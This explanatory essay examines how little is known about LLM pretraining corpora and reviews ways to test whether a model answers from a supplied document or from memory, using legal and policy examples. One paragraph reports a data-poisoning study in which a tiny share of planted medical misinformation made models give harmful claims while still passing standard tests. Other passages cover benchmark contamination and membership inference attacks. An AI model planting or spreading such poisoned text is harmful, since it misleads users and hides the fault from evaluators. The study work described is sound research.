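A detector can find an unsupported claim only after the model has made it. If an organisation knew which rules a model had memorised, and in which version, it could predict where errors were likely and check those answers first. That requires knowing what was in the pretraining corpus, which is usually too large for even its developer to read and which most developers keep secret.

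### More text than anyone can read

Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and DeepSeek reported 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3 later that year. Alibaba's figure for Qwen 3, released in 2025, is 36 trillion. An English token averages about 0.75 words. At 250 words a minute, without ever stopping, one person would read 15 trillion tokens in

$$\frac{15\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{250\times 60\times 24\times 365}\approx 85{,}600 \text{ years}$$

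A thousand people who each read for 2,000 hours a year would need 375 years.

Developers therefore rely on programs, which can count how much text came from each website, remove duplicates, identify languages and find every page that contains a given phrase. It is harder for a program to check whether a page describes the law correctly. A search for "574b" near "schriftlich" would find pages that give the old rule on tenants' objections, but also pages that quote it to explain that it has changed. The search would miss advice to post a signed letter if the page didn't name the section.

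People can also read a random sample, which works well for common kinds of text and badly for rare ones. If a sample of $n$ documents contains none of a certain kind, we can be 95% confident that such documents make up less than about $3/n$ of the corpus, because $(1-3/n)^n \approx 0.05$. If someone reads 10,000 documents from a corpus of 365 million and finds nothing about section 574b, the corpus could still contain almost 110,000 documents about it, probably far more than a model needs to memorise the rule.

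A developer could instead have a language model read everything. At an assumed price of ten cents per million tokens, 15 trillion tokens would cost 1.5 million dollars, which a large developer could afford. But to label a page as outdated, the model must compare the law when the page was written with the law now. If it relies on memorised knowledge, it may accept an outdated rule as current, as judge models sometimes do when they grade answers. Even a 1% error rate would mislabel 3.65 million of 365 million documents.

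### Documentation debt

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) named this problem "documentation debt" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critique of ever larger language models. The debt builds up when developers collect data without recording what it is, until there is too much to document afterwards. They argued that without documentation, nobody can trace a model's harmful behaviour to its data or hold anyone to account for it. They recommended that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can document.

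One reply is that researchers can still learn a lot about a large corpus after it is built. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, propose documenting web data at three levels: where and when the text originated, what it contains, and what the filters removed. They concede that some usual advice for smaller datasets doesn't transfer. For example, web pages often give no information about their authors.

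This kind of documentation describes a corpus mostly through totals and samples. A researcher can learn from it how much of the text came from government websites, but needs access to the data to find out which version of a leave policy the corpus contains.

### What researchers found in open corpora

Dodge and colleagues tested their approach on C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Its creators built it from an April 2019 snapshot of the web, keeping about 156 billion of the snapshot's 1.4 trillion tokens of English text. They used it to train T5, which often kept giving its memorised answers in the 2021 experiments with swapped names. C4 is about a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1's corpus, but one person would still need most of a thousand years to read it.

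The largest single source of text in C4 was Google Patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so some or all of these may be machine translations. Some of the older patents had first gone through text-recognition software, which also adds errors. C4 also contained almost 34 million tokens from US military websites.

Dodge and colleagues estimated the age of C4's text by looking up when the Internet Archive had first recorded each of a million sampled addresses. About 92% of the pages appeared to date from 2011 to 2019, and some were 10 to 20 years old when the snapshot was taken. However, the Archive had recorded only about 65% of C4's addresses, and it sometimes reached a page months after it went online. The method also dates a page's address rather than its current wording. A government page first recorded in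 2012 may show a law as amended in 2018, while a 2012 blog post probably still gives the old rule.

C4's sources were geographically uneven too. In a sample of 175,000 addresses, 51.3% of the pages came from servers in the United States, and India had only 3.4% as many pages as the US. Server location is a rough guide to a text's origin, because many websites use foreign data centres. Still, C4 probably contains far more about American tenancy law than about Indian tenancy law, so a model trained on it could fill a gap in an Indian lease with an American rule.

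Dodge and colleagues also searched for contamination, meaning test material that had ended up in the training data. About 5% of the examples in two parts of LAMA, a test of memorised facts, appeared word for word in C4. In datasets where a model has to write a summary or description, between 1.9% and 24.9% of the reference texts were also in C4. The search ignored capitalisation and punctuation but otherwise required an exact match, so it would have missed any reworded test question.

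One filter deleted every page that contained a word from a list of "bad" words. It removed about 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, and disproportionately affected text by and about minorities. Such a filter could plausibly also delete judgments and statutes on sexual offences, leaving a model with less accurate text on that area of law, but the study did not examine this.

Researchers also need access to training data to check whether it is the source of a model's behaviour. Dodge and colleagues confirmed an earlier finding that a question-answering model associated the word "Jewish" with positive statements more often than "Arab". They then counted emotionally loaded words in C4 paragraphs that mentioned either group. Of these words, 73.2% were positive near "Jewish" and 65.7% near "Arab". This difference matches the model's bias but does not prove that C4 caused it.

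BookCorpus is much smaller, at about 985 million words, and one person reading without sleep could finish it in seven and a half years. Developers used it to train Google's BERT and early versions of OpenAI's GPT. Its creators had described it in one paragraph and six summary statistics. Bandy and Vincent (2021) wrote the missing documentation years later in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, using a standard list of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents and collection.

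"A Retrospective Datasheet for BookCorpus" found that the dataset's 11,038 books included only 7,185 different ones. Six books appeared five times each, and models memorise repeated text more readily. 98 files were empty, and hundreds more fell short of the supposed 20,000-word minimum. Romance novels made up 26% of the collection. A notice telling readers who had not bought the book to buy their own copy appeared 788 times.

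Even for a dataset of this size, Bandy and Vincent could only partly explain why the book files contained 173 million fewer words than the version split into sentences. The creators had stopped distributing the original files, and Bandy and Vincent got a copy only through a security hole in the project's website, which they then reported.

These audits partly support the reply to Bender, Gebru and colleagues. Outsiders documented both corpora after the fact and found problems that nobody had reported. But they could download the text they studied, and the developers of the best-known current models don't make their training data available for download.

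### What developers disclose

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information about their main model, from training data to usage policies. The average score was 40.69. The previous year's average was 58, but the two are not directly comparable because the researchers replaced more than half of the criteria and tightened several others.

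Training data was the weakest area. Five criteria covered the data's size, languages and subject matter, and whether outsiders could access or reassemble it. Companies met 15% of these on average. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, met none. Only Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer disclosed how much data they had used. Companies averaged 31% on the criteria for how they acquired their data.

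Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data. Competition may also discourage them, although Wan and colleagues make that point about computing resources rather than data. But IBM met every criterion on data and computing, so a company can disclose this information. IBM may have less to lose, however, because its models compete less directly with the most capable ones.

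Companies can also stop disclosing what they once disclosed. In *What Carries Forward?* (October 2026), Islam and Zaman audited 41 model releases from 17 families, applying 24 of the Index's criteria to pretraining only. They classed 27 of the releases as open-weight, meaning the developer had published the model's weights but little else. They classed the other 14 as open-source or reproducible, meaning the developer had also published training code and either the data or enough information to reassemble it. GPT-5.6 scored the releases first, and both researchers then checked every score against the documents.

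The average score was 8.90 out of 24, the median was 6, and no release scored above 18. Open-weight releases averaged 5.19 and reproducible ones 16.07. The two groups' scores did not overlap, partly because releasing code and data earned a model points and also placed it in the reproducible group. The table lists some of the criteria and how many releases met each one.

| What the developer had to disclose | Open-weight (of 27) | Reproducible (of 14) |
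|---|---|---|
| Stages of training | 27 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of acquiring data | 5 | 14 |
| Largest public datasets used | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each main language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each subject or type of source | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to reassemble the data | 0 | 14 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

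Developers of open-weight models usually disclose the amount of text they used but rarely its contents. The size of the corpus is almost useless to a user who wants to know whether a model learned an old rule.

The zeros in the last two rows are partly due to strict criteria. To earn the point for overlap, a developer had to report it for every capability test whose results it published. No developer did, though some reported part of it. Meta described its method for Llama 3.1 and gave results for major tests, but it left some out and scored zero. Without a complete report, a high score on a test of legal questions may show only that the questions were in the model's training data. The criterion on outside access requires the developer to name an independent party, which may be why even models with public training data failed it.

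Islam and Zaman also compared successive releases within ten families. The score fell in 11 of the 24 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7. Later releases newly met 28 criteria but missed 38 that their predecessors had met. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Microsoft's Phi rose from 5 to 9, then fell to 3.

Meta was less specific about the sources of its training data for Llama 3.1 than for the first Llama. For the first version, it named seven sources and gave the share of each, such as 67% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 4.5% from Wikipedia. For Llama 3.1, it gave four broad categories, the largest being "general knowledge" at half of the data. The total score still rose from 6 for Llama 2 to 8 for Llama 3.1 because Meta described its filtering in more detail. The total can also stay the same when models meet different criteria. OLMo 2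 and OLMo 3, two fully open models, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 met three criteria that OLMo 2 had missed and missed three that OLMo 2 had met.

A lost point doesn't prove that a developer withdrew anything. Islam and Zaman credited older documentation only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a developer lost the point if it kept the same data but didn't say so.

The problem is probably worse than these averages indicate. The audit covers only models with downloadable weights, which excludes the main commercial ones, and normally only those with a technical report. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, which does not appear in the audit.

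### Laws that require a summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required every company that puts a new general-purpose AI model on the European market to publish a summary of the model's training data. Companies have until August 2027 to do the same for older models. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain.

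The developer reports the size of its text data by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 would both fall in the top band, although one corpus is more than twice the size of the other. The developer must name large public datasets and give the month in which it last collected data. If it crawled the web itself, it must also give the period of collection and list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content collected. Smaller companies can list fewer. If the developer licensed data from rights holders, it has to disclose only that the licences exist and whether they cover text, images or other media.

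The template does not require a list of individual documents or the exact mix of sources. The European Commission argues that this much detail would go beyond a "summary" and that developers have trade secrets to protect. For older models, the Commission lets developers leave gaps where information is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, as long as they explain why. In effect, the EU accepts that some developers may no longer be able to find out what they used.

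Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four published summaries, all from smaller developers, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The best came from Apertus, a Swiss public project, and scored 93% for transparency. A similar file that Microsoft had published with its Phi-4 model scored 33%. Its answer to the question of whether the training data included public data was that Microsoft "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

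The EU could not yet penalise anyone at that time, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August. The Office can check whether a developer has filled in the template properly, but will not check whether particular works were in the training data.

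California's AB 2013 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Generative artificial intelligence*. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since 2022 and available to Californians, free or paid. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its website. Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) lists twelve required items, including the sources or owners of the data and the number of data points. The law firm publisher Conventus Law also includes the period of collection, the dates of first use, and whether the data contains copyrighted or AI-generated material.

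A tenant's adviser could sometimes use a summary to rule out one version of section 574b as the one a model had learned. The amendment became law in 2024, so a model whose developer last collected data in 2022 can't have learned the new wording in training. If collection ended in June 2025, the data could include the new wording, but it could also include thousands of pages with the old wording. The summary's list of domain names might include the German government's website for federal law, which replaces a section's text when parliament amends it. A crawler would have copied the old sentence in 2023 and the new one in 2025, but the summary would look the same in either case if the collection period covered both years.

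The summaries are even less useful for a company's own policies. A company's domain may be too small to be listed. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary, and the answer wouldn't identify the page or its version. If the developer got the policy from a private dataset, the summary may give only a general description of that dataset.

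Legislators designed these laws mainly to help copyright owners and others enforce their rights, and a list of domains is a reasonable start for that. But finding out which version of a text is in a corpus requires searching the corpus.

### What an unaudited corpus may contain

Pretraining corpora almost certainly contain repealed and amended law, partly through old judgments like the Thai ones in *NitiBench+*. Developers have no reason to delete these judgments, because they remain part of the legal record. A developer could label each page with its date, but a model would also need to learn that a newer statute overrides an older judgment.

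Wrong summaries are harder to find, since they may carry a recent date and cite the right section. A forum post may confuse text form with written form, or a law firm may forget to update one paragraph of an otherwise current page. Court filings are another possible source, since a later crawl could pick up the Delaware brief that misdescribed *Perconti*, which attributes a false principle to a real case. AI-generated pages add to the problem because a model's outdated answer can become training data for the next model. Before ChatGPT existed, Dodge and colleagues already expected the share of machine-generated text on the web to grow.

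Someone can also plant false statements in a training corpus. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a corpus's tokens with medical misinformation. Models trained on it were more likely to make harmful medical claims, but they scored as well on standard medical tests as models trained on clean data, so those tests would not have alerted a developer to the problem.

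The experiment concerned medicine and used models much smaller than today's leading ones. A falsehood about a famous law would appear among thousands of correct pages, but an obscure local rule may be described correctly on only a few, so a handful of false pages could outnumber them. Honest mistakes could outnumber correct pages in the same way, and they are probably much more common than planted falsehoods. A user who gets the wrong deadline cannot tell which kind caused it.

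## Finding out whether a model has already seen a text

A memorised rule causes a visible error only when the supplied document gives a different one. The two rules usually agree, because most provisions do not change in a given year and most company policies resemble one another.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 questions about a statute, and the document differs from what the model memorised on 20 of them. A model that never looks at the document scores 98%. In general, if a model falls back on memory for a share $r$ of questions, and the document departs from memory on a share $d$, the test shows an error rate of about

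$$r \times d$$

With $r$ = 10% and $d$ = 2%, the tester would see two wrong answers in 1,000, which most testers would dismiss as noise. Only the 20 questions can reveal the fault, and a tester without the training data doesn't know which ones they are. A random sample of 100 of the 1,000 questions would include two of them on average, and none about 12% of the time.

### When a reading test becomes a memory test

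Researchers often test a model's reading with published questions about public documents. If the questions or the documents are in the pretraining corpus, the test is contaminated and part of the score measures memory. *LastingBench* (2025) removed the passages from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, still scored 0.41 out of 1, and they scored 0.35 on 2WikiMQA, another such test.

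A model that learned the facts from Wikipedia can score well without the passages, even if the questions were not in its training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked test questions by giving four base models (models that have had only pretraining) a few solved examples and a new question, then letting them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base continued with other questions from the same tests, in order and with their answers. It reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, while the other three reproduced none. On DROP, a reading test, the four models reproduced 1.9% to 3.3% of the examples in full, including passage, question and answer. Counting every leaked example as wrong lowered ERNIE's average score over 20 tests from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first place to last.

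The same study describes an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker in which contamination produced a context-memory conflict. Terminal-Bench gives AI agents computing tasks and grades them with hidden tests, some of which check rules that the instructions leave out. In 23.3% of its attempts, Kimi K3.1 stated such rules as if they were part of its instructions, while its predecessor never did. When the researchers edited a task file to contradict one of the rules, Kimi K3.1 kept applying the original rule.

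### Searching a corpus

Developers of fully open models publish their training data, so anyone can search it. Search tools index the data first because scanning trillions of tokens for each query would be too slow.

*Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes a very small record of a training corpus that can be used to check whether the corpus contains a text. A program cuts each document into consecutive 50-character pieces. For each piece, it uses hash functions, which turn text into numbers, to mark a few positions in a long array. To check a new text, it looks for 50-character stretches whose positions are all marked. A stored piece always matches, and about one unstored piece in a thousand matches by accident. The array for the Pile, a public corpus, takes up only 3% as much space as the text. The array contains no readable text, so a commercial developer could publish one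 without releasing its corpus.

Such an array can't show which page a match came from or when someone wrote it, and it misses reworded copies. It can also miss a short text that falls across the boundary between two pieces. Only a text of at least 99 characters is certain to contain a whole piece, and the old first sentence of section 574b has 76. The array would detect a single copy of that sentence about 54% of the time, but with hundreds of copies it would almost certainly detect at least one.

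A larger index can also display the pages. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of web text in 50 days on one machine. The index takes up 44% as much space as the text, and counting a short phrase takes less than half a second. They searched for 24 well-known tests and found heavy contamination in several, up to 40% for the reading test SQuAD. The index is useful even for models with secret corpora, because it includes three snapshots of Common Crawl from early 2025 and developers draw on much the same public web. A phrase that appears on thousands of those pages has probably reached most large models.

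*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool built for the fully open OLMo models, starts from the model's answer instead. It finds stretches of the answer that occur word for word in 4.6 trillion tokens of training data and displays the pages they appear on, in about 4.5 seconds on average. Liu and colleagues warn that a match does not mean the page caused the answer. If a tenant supplies a statute that is also in the training data and the model quotes a sentence from it, OLMoTrace will find the same match whether the model copied the sentence from the prompt or recalled it. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found it ineffective on passages of code longer than 15 tokens with renamed variables, because each new name interrupts the match.

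### Tracing an answer to its training examples

Influence functions are an attempt to get at causes. They estimate how a prediction would change if the developer had left one example out of the training data. Retraining the model once per example would answer the question directly but is unaffordable, so researchers use the approximation

$$I(z,q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's error on training example $z$, and $L(q)$ is its error on the answer under investigation. The gradient $\nabla$ lists how an error would change with a small change to each weight, and $H^{-1}$ corrects for the curvature of the training error. An example scores highly if learning from it changes the weights in a way that also makes the answer more likely. The calculation requires the weights, the training data and a lot of computation.

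Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked whether the high-scoring examples contain the relevant fact. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained second versions without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. For facts that only the first versions learned, on average at most 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both names. In the Wikipedia experiment, about two-thirds mentioned only one of them.

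Removing those sentences had also lowered accuracy on facts by only three to four percentage points, from about 20%. The test was multiple-choice, so some of the remaining correct answers may be good guesses. But models also seem to learn facts from text that never states them outright. If so, even a perfect search for statements of a rule would miss some of the text that taught the model that rule.

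Facts that many documents repeat are harder to trace. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, taught a model invented facts and varied how many documents stated each one. One common method, TRAK, recovered about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, and less than 10% when there were 50. The usual measure of training error is partly to blame. For a token that the model predicts with probability $p$, the gradient of that error is

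$$\nabla L_{\text{CE}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{CE}} = -\log p$ and $L_{\text{odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If the model is already 99% sure that "written" comes next, the factor $1-p$ shrinks that word's contribution to a hundredth, and the less predictable words around it drown it out. Yu and colleagues switched to the second measure and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, so some of the weakness is repairable.

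The results also depend on how closely a question follows the source. *Test of Time* (2025) used 40 research papers from OLMo 2's training data, in a pool of 10,000 documents. Influence methods ranked the right paper first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of questions that a language model had written about the papers. Still, the methods do more than match words. *DATE-LM* (2025) removed the overlap in wording that helps keyword search and found that influence methods then outperformed it.

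### Membership inference

When the corpus is secret, a tester can try to infer from the model alone whether a text was in it. Training improves a model's predictions of its training text, so a model that predicts a text unusually well may have been trained on it. The tester needs the probability the model assigns to each token. Researchers measure success by AUC, the chance that the test scores a random training text higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

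*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tested five methods for telling whether a text was in a model's training data, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Except on GitHub code, no method reached an AUC of 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. Models typically train on each document about once, among billions of others, which leaves little evidence for these methods to detect.

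Stronger methods train extra "reference" models, some with the text and some without, to learn what difference the text makes. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained more than 4,000 of them for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). Under ordinary training conditions, the AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, depending on the size of the target model. For one small model, it rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the researchers halved the training data and trained on it twice. Nobody outside a large developer could afford to train reference models for a current commercial system.

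Ke, Liu and colleagues proposed a correction for text that is easy to predict even if the model has never seen it, in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (September 2026). Their score takes the model's error at each token and subtracts a multiple of its uncertainty, so a good prediction counts for more where the model had many plausible options. It improved average AUC by up to 3.5%. One of the test sets, WikiMIA, separates seen from unseen pages by date. Duan and colleagues had criticised this design because a method can succeed by detecting newer topics.

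Nik Khah (2026), in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, looked up exact sentence counts in two open corpora rather than guessing what the models had seen. A simple test for whether a model had seen a sentence scored 0.60 on ordinary sentences from novels, and it did no better on those with hundreds of copies than on those with fewer than ten. It scored 0.83 on famous lines with a median of about 1,200 copies. With the same model and famous lines, the score rose to 0.94 when the unseen comparison sentences were replaced with ones in a different style.

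Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to the old and new wording of a statute may not show which version it has learned. Nik Khah changed one word in each of 92 sentences and found that the model assigned the original a higher probability in more than 90% of pairs, by about the same margin whether the corpus contained one copy or a hundred. The difference came mostly from the choice of words. A model may likewise assign "in writing" a higher probability than "in text form" simply because it is the more common phrase. That could still cause a wrong answer, but it isn't evidence that the model trained on the old section.

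Near-duplicates are a particular problem for law. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in unseen text also occur in the training data. The average was 32.5% for Wikipedia and 62.3% for FreeLaw, a collection of legal texts. The new section 574b shares nearly all its words with the old one, so a model trained only on the old version would predict most of the new one well. For such text, a yes-or-no answer about whether it was in the training data may not be very informative.

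### Asking the model to recite the text

A tester can also give the model the opening of a text and see whether it continues the text word for word. This requires only the ability to send prompts. A long exact continuation is strong evidence that the model has seen the text, and a short one is weaker evidence. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 2 32B supply the last ten tokens of Wikipedia passages. It completed 7.54% of the passages it had trained on, but also 1.84% of similar passages written after its training. About 24% of the apparent recitations were therefore text the model could predict without having trained on it.

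Cooper and colleagues recommend giving the model comparable texts that it can't have seen and calculating

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + k}{N + 1}$$

where $N$ is the number of unseen texts and $k$ is how many of them the model reproduces at least as readily as the text in question. With 99 unseen texts and $k$ = 0, the result is 1%, so predictability alone is an unlikely explanation. Good comparison texts are hard to find for a statute, since legal drafting is so formulaic. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) adds that a model can sometimes complete a text exactly although the text itself was not in its training data.

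If the model fails to recite the text, the tester has learned nothing. Cooper and colleagues found that a passage from a book could count as memorised by Llama 3.1 70B even if the model would produce it with a probability of only $10^{-27}$, far too low for anyone to see it happen. The changed part of section 574b is only a few tokens long, too short to show whether the model has memorised the sentence. A model can also know the signature rule from law-firm websites without being able to recite the statute.

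### Tests that need only the model's answers

Someone can test whether a model uses a document by varying the document, without knowing what the model was trained on.

The simplest test compares the model's answers with and without the document. In *MGAL* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, models averaged 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. At most 0.31 of the score could have come from memory or guessing, so at least 0.42 required the document. *LongBench* (2023) had already proposed reporting this difference to correct for memorisation. The difference may understate how much a model used the document, because the model may also have read it for questions it could have answered without it. Models in *MGAL* could often answer some questions without the document, including those about general policy, but when a document named two obstacles, a model without the text answered "many".

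A closed-book run also helps with the 20 hidden questions. The tester asks all 1,000 questions without the document and picks out those where the model's answer differs from the document's. This won't find all 20, since a model that has memorised both versions of a rule may give the new one without the document and the old one later. Developers of reading tests usually want to remove questions that models can answer without the document. *RECON* (2026), a test of long case files, dropped 190 of its 1,604 questions because at least two of three models answered them correctly without the file. A tester looking for masked reliance on memory should keep such questions and alter the documents.

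The altered-document test changes a fact in the document and checks whether the answer changes with it. When memory and document agree, this is the most direct test, because it makes them disagree. Blair-Stanek and colleagues did this with US statutes in BLT. The new fact must be plausible and replace the old one everywhere in the text, or it may be reasonable for the model not to use it. Even then, some of the extra errors may not come from memory. Kochelka and colleagues found that small and medium-sized models added unsupported information about twice as often to entries they classed as altered or invented as to entries they classed as true. The tester should therefore count how often the *original* fact reappears, not just how often the answer is wrong.

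Removing the relevant passage tests whether the model fills gaps. If the text no longer states a deadline but the model still gives the usual one, it probably supplied the deadline from memory, unless something else in the text implies it.

Finally, a tester can use documents that the model can't have seen. *RepLiQA* (2024) does this for reading comprehension and makes about 20% of its questions unanswerable. *OKBench* (2025) bases its questions on fresh news. Its human annotators got only 10% right before reading the articles, and all of them chose the right answer afterwards. Such tests measure reading with little help from memory, but they reveal little about whether memory overrides the document, since the model has no memorised version of it. News articles also stop being unseen once a later model has trained on them.

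### A protocol for an organisation's own policy

Suppose an employer's leave policy requires four weeks' notice, and staff ask a chatbot about it. The employer could run the following test without knowing anything about the training data.

1. Collect about 60 questions that staff really ask and that the policy answers. Record the expected answer and the sentence that supports it.
2. Ask each question several times with no policy in the prompt.
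3. Ask again with the real policy, through the same software that staff use, and save the complete prompts.
4. Make a test copy with plausible new values, such as six weeks instead of four, and ask again. The copy must stay out of the live collection.
5. Delete each supporting sentence in turn, along with any repetition of it, and ask once more.
6. Have a person compare the answers with the text, since a judge model may share the chatbot's memorised knowledge.

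The four answers to each question can then be read together.

| No policy | Real policy: four weeks | Altered policy: six weeks | Notice rule deleted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four weeks | Four weeks | Six weeks | "The policy does not say" | The model follows the policy |
| Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks | Four weeks | Memory overrides the policy, and agreement had hidden it |
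| Four weeks | Four weeks | Six weeks | Four weeks | The model reads the policy but fills gaps from memory |
| Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks | Two weeks | Memory overrides the policy, and ordinary use would reveal it |

The saved prompts are needed to rule out a search error, such as retrieving last year's policy.

Sixty questions are enough to find a common fault but not a rare one. By the earlier rule of thumb for samples, no failures in 60 independent questions means only that the true rate is probably below 5%. The protocol would also miss errors on subjects nobody thought to ask about, and those that appear only in long conversations or long answers. It can't fully separate memory from guessing either, because "four weeks" may just be a plausible guess for a leave policy. That distinction hardly matters to the employer, because the answer is unsupported either way. The results apply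 only to the version tested, so the employer would have to repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt or the search software.

### Whether the corpus still matters

There is a good case that an organisation that can test a model's behaviour directly has little reason to ask for access to its training data. People are harmed by a model's answers rather than its training data, and a model trained on an outdated rule may never repeat it when the current text is in the prompt. A closed-book question also shows what a model remembers more quickly than membership inference, which is little better than guessing for ordinary text.

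But a test reveals reliance on memory only for the facts it covers. A tester can alter 60 facts in a leave policy, but can't alter every rule in a civil code and try every phrasing of every question. If the training corpus were searchable, the tester could count how many pages give the old and new versions of each rule and start with the rules where the counts differ most. For amended statutes, the published list of amendments already helps testers choose which rules to check. A searchable corpus would help most where no such list exists, as with errors on law-firm websites, a neighbouring state's deadlines, or clauses that most leave policies contain but one employer's does not.

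Access would also make the tests more trustworthy. An organisation that buys a model because of its reading scores can't currently check whether the developer trained it on the test questions. A published index like the one Marone and Van Durme propose would let the organisation check for exact copies of the questions and look up its own 2023 leave policy.

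## Making models rely on the document

A developer or operator can try to keep memorised knowledge out of an answer by changing the prompt, how each token is chosen, the model's weights, the pretraining text or the software around the model. Only a developer can change the pretraining text, though anyone can edit a prompt. Some of these methods make a model follow the document when it conflicts with memorised knowledge, but do little when the document doesn't contain the answer.

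### Prompting

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the document. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models*, compared several such prompts on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model. Like Longpre and colleagues, they replaced the answers in passages with other names, and they kept only questions that the model could answer from memory. One prompt added "based on the given text" to the question. Another put "Bob said" before the passage and asked for the answer "in Bob's opinion". The idea was that a model can recall a fact without reading the passage but can learn Bob's opinion only from Bob's words.

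With a plain prompt, 35.2% of the answers that matched either the original or the substituted name gave the original. Adding "based on the given text" lowered this to 16.6%, and attributing the passage to someone named Bob lowered it to 11.0%. The lowest figure, 3.0%, came from combining the attribution to Bob with an instruction and up to 16 solved examples containing altered facts. Adding examples with unaltered facts to the plain prompt raised the figure to 53.3%, probably because those examples too could be answered from memory.

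The same prompts also helped when the answer was missing. On about 50 questions whose retrieved text lacked the answer, text-davinci-003 chose "I don't know" 30.6% of the time with the plain prompt and 87.8% with the prompt that combined Bob with an instruction, and it still answered every answerable question correctly. Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, was less selective. With the combined prompt and a few examples, it abstained correctly 91.8% of the time but got only 43.5% of the answerable questions right, down from 88.7% with the plain prompt and no examples.

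*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off in six newer open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave the models passages that were true but concerned the wrong year, place or person, such as California's minimum wage for 2016 when the question was about 2015. On questions that the models answered correctly without a document, they gave the passage's wrong answer 29.3% of the time. The researchers then told the models to use only text that applied to the question, not to correct it from outside knowledge, and to abstain if no such text was available. Wrong answers fell to 15.1% and abstentions rose from 12.2% to 77.9%, but accuracy with the right passage also fell, from 98.7% to 91.3%.

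The effect of an instruction varies widely between studies. In Jeripity Venkata's one-sentence tests, telling commercial models which source to use changed the share of answers that followed the document by about 90 percentage points, whereas Kochelka and colleagues found almost no effect. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, found both a large effect and almost none with a single pair of prompts. They gave models fluent, news-style passages that stated a false answer. One prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and asked for the answer it believed correct. The other asked it to check the passage and base its answer mainly on it.

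For events before the models' knowledge cutoffs, the second prompt raised the share of GPT-5.1's answers that followed the passage from 42.7% to 74.8%. For later events, the share was 92.0% with the first prompt and 91.2% with the second. GPT-5.1 had memorised almost nothing about those events, so it followed the passage with either prompt. The models in the Kochelka study had also learned little about the local facts in their test. An instruction is therefore most likely to matter when the model has learned a competing answer well, such as the old signature rule in section 574b. This doesn't explain everything, because the second prompt also raised the share for later events from 80.5% to 94.2% in o4-mini, another OpenAI model.

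An operator can also have the model quote the relevant sentence before answering. The quotation then becomes part of the answer so far, where copying heads can use it, and copying is the task that contradictions affect least. A program can compare the quotation with the document character by character, without a judge model. None of the prompting studies above tested quoting first, so its effect on faithfulness is uncertain. The comparison checks only the quotation, so a model could quote "in text form" correctly and then wrongly explain that this means a signed letter.

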